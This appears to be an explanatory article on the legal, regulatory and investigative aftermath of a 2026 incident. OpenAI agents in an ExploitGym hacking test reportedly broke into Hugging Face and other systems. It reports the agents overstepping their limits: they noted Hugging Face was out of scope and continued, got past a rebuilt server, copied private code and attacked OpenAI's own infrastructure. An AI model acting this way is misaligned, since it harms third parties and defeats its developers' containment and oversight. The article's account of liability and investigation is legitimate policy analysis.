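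Under that ruling, it is no excuse that an experiment went further than planned. The ruling does not settle OpenAI's case, because Morris deliberately sent his program into other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay contained. A commenter on Schneier's post similarly calls OpenAI's conduct closer to recklessness and says the problem is a gap in the statute. Recklessness is easier to argue because staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June.

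Existing legal doctrines on acting through others do not fully cover AI agents. seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, compares an agent to a dog whose owner orders it to attack. The owner's intent counts because the dog cannot form any, but the owner must have intended the attack. Employers, by contrast, are responsible for what their staff do on the job, so OpenAI would have been responsible if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test. Software is not an employee, however, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover it.

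Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders favour something close to that extension. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), they argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since otherwise a company could escape liability by replacing its staff with software. Under this rule, the UK institute would bear more responsibility for its July tests than Anthropic would.

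### Negligence and strict liability

A claimant suing for negligence doesn't have to prove intent, but must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Hugging Face could point to the alert of 27 June and to the rebuilt server that agents got past within two days. OpenAI could answer that the agents used previously unknown flaws and that weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems contributed to the loss. Courts often reduce damages when the claimant was also careless, which would matter even more for WorkOS because its security was weak.

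The amount of damage is a practical obstacle to suing. Hugging Face could put a price on rebuilding its infrastructure, but RubyGems mostly lost new registrations and its small team's time. Those losses may not be worth a lawsuit, and negligence law may not cover them because courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

Intellectual property law could offer another route to liability. Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, reports that the agents downloaded private code and stored some of it publicly, raising the question of whether a developer is liable for these acts. Copyright infringement in the United States does not require intent, but courts usually look for a deliberate act of copying by the defendant, so they would still have to decide whether the agents' copying counts as the developer's.

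Strict liability would avoid this by making the developer pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom seldo also cites, has argued that courts should apply this rule to advanced AI, as they do to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The forum proposal *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and would treat an agent's acts as the deploying company's own. Where the law requires intent, it would look for that intent in the AI.

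The July incident would be an easy case under that proposal, because agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope and continued. But written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model believes, and a company could reduce its liability by keeping fewer records of that reasoning. Strict liability based only on harm avoids this problem because courts don't have to decide what an agent meant. It still gives developers a reason to prevent intrusions, though it may also make them slower to admit that one happened.

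Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, also wants developers to answer for their agents. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that he rejects the idea that agents simply "break loose" and compares them to tools that do what someone tells them. The comparison is imperfect, because ExploitGym's instructions ruled out the routes the agents took. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes a narrower and stronger version of his view, that developers should pay for the harm when their instructions in hacking tests lead to real hacks.

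### The official inquiries

The FTC, Ferguson's agency, is conducting the most formal inquiry in the United States. It took the first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. On 14 October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as it confirmed to CBS News. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also plans to question executives.

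The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception would require a misleading claim, for example about how safe a product was. Unfairness requires substantial injury to consumers, which is difficult to show when an agent in a test has entered another company's servers. The lawsuit that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October does not help to show such injury. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* groups it with the agent incidents, but The News International lists it as a case about young users' safety and mental health.

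In the US Senate, Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September.

The Australian hearing has produced the fullest public record so far. Kwon apologised for OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI told the committee it would welcome mandatory incident reporting. The government set up a task force and began considering whether the Medicare access had broken Australian law. On 23 November it released almost 100 pages of correspondence, and it is preparing AI safety legislation for 2027.

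American officials have meanwhile become more cautious about punishment. At its meeting on 12 November, the task force urged agencies to ease liability for cyber incidents, but reports differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes protection for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a 12-month limit on liability meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents.

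Under Geller's version of the limit, Hugging Face could report a break-in without fear of a fine. If the limit also covers developers, it could protect OpenAI from regulators over the same event. CNA's account, which mentions help for providers of critical infrastructure, is closer to Geller's. Ferguson attended the meeting as a member of the task force, which is urging agencies to hold back while his own agency investigates.

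### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' conduct in more depth than any other outside group, but OpenAI largely set the terms. On 29 July, they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the models, their instructions, and what the agents had done and why. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and added a question about whether ExploitGym had contributed.

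The first visit lasted two days. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. By the end they had used roughly $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models. OpenAI deserves credit for the return visits, because the later data let the investigators revise their report substantially.

Some limits on the investigation remained until it ended. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs and the causes in training. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them into the public version. OpenAI also suggested changes to tone and emphasis, some of which the investigators made. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

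Critics say these terms were far too narrow, because the dates left out both the message boards of May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some do not consider the work independent at all, because the developer can redact the report and refuse to invite its authors next time.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that pressure, writing that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their findings don't seem to favour OpenAI, since they include hundreds of its agents knowingly joining an attack. The terms probably limited which questions they could answer more than they softened the answers.

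METR had proposed something much broader the day before the agreement. As The Decoder summarises it, companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review a root-cause investigation of the worst ones. They would be able to:

- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- read complete transcripts and interview staff;
- search the training data for earlier examples;
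- ideally, have a model retrained without parts of that data, to see whether the behaviour disappears.

At OpenAI, the investigators got the transcripts and could question staff, but they could not run the main model or study its training. A full investigation might take weeks or months, so METR suggests a shorter first inquiry to establish the basic facts. Both would still require the company's agreement.

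Legal risk may make developers less willing to share records of incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's plans also cover the investigators. A developer might hesitate to show transcripts to a group that a regulator can question.

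A bill in the US House of Representatives, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would separate finding causes from assigning liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA that would determine the causes of major incidents and recommend changes. It could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face liability based on its findings. The board that investigates American air crashes works similarly, and courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in suits for damages. The proposed board would need only a majority vote of its members to open an investigation, whereas METR needs a developer's invitation.
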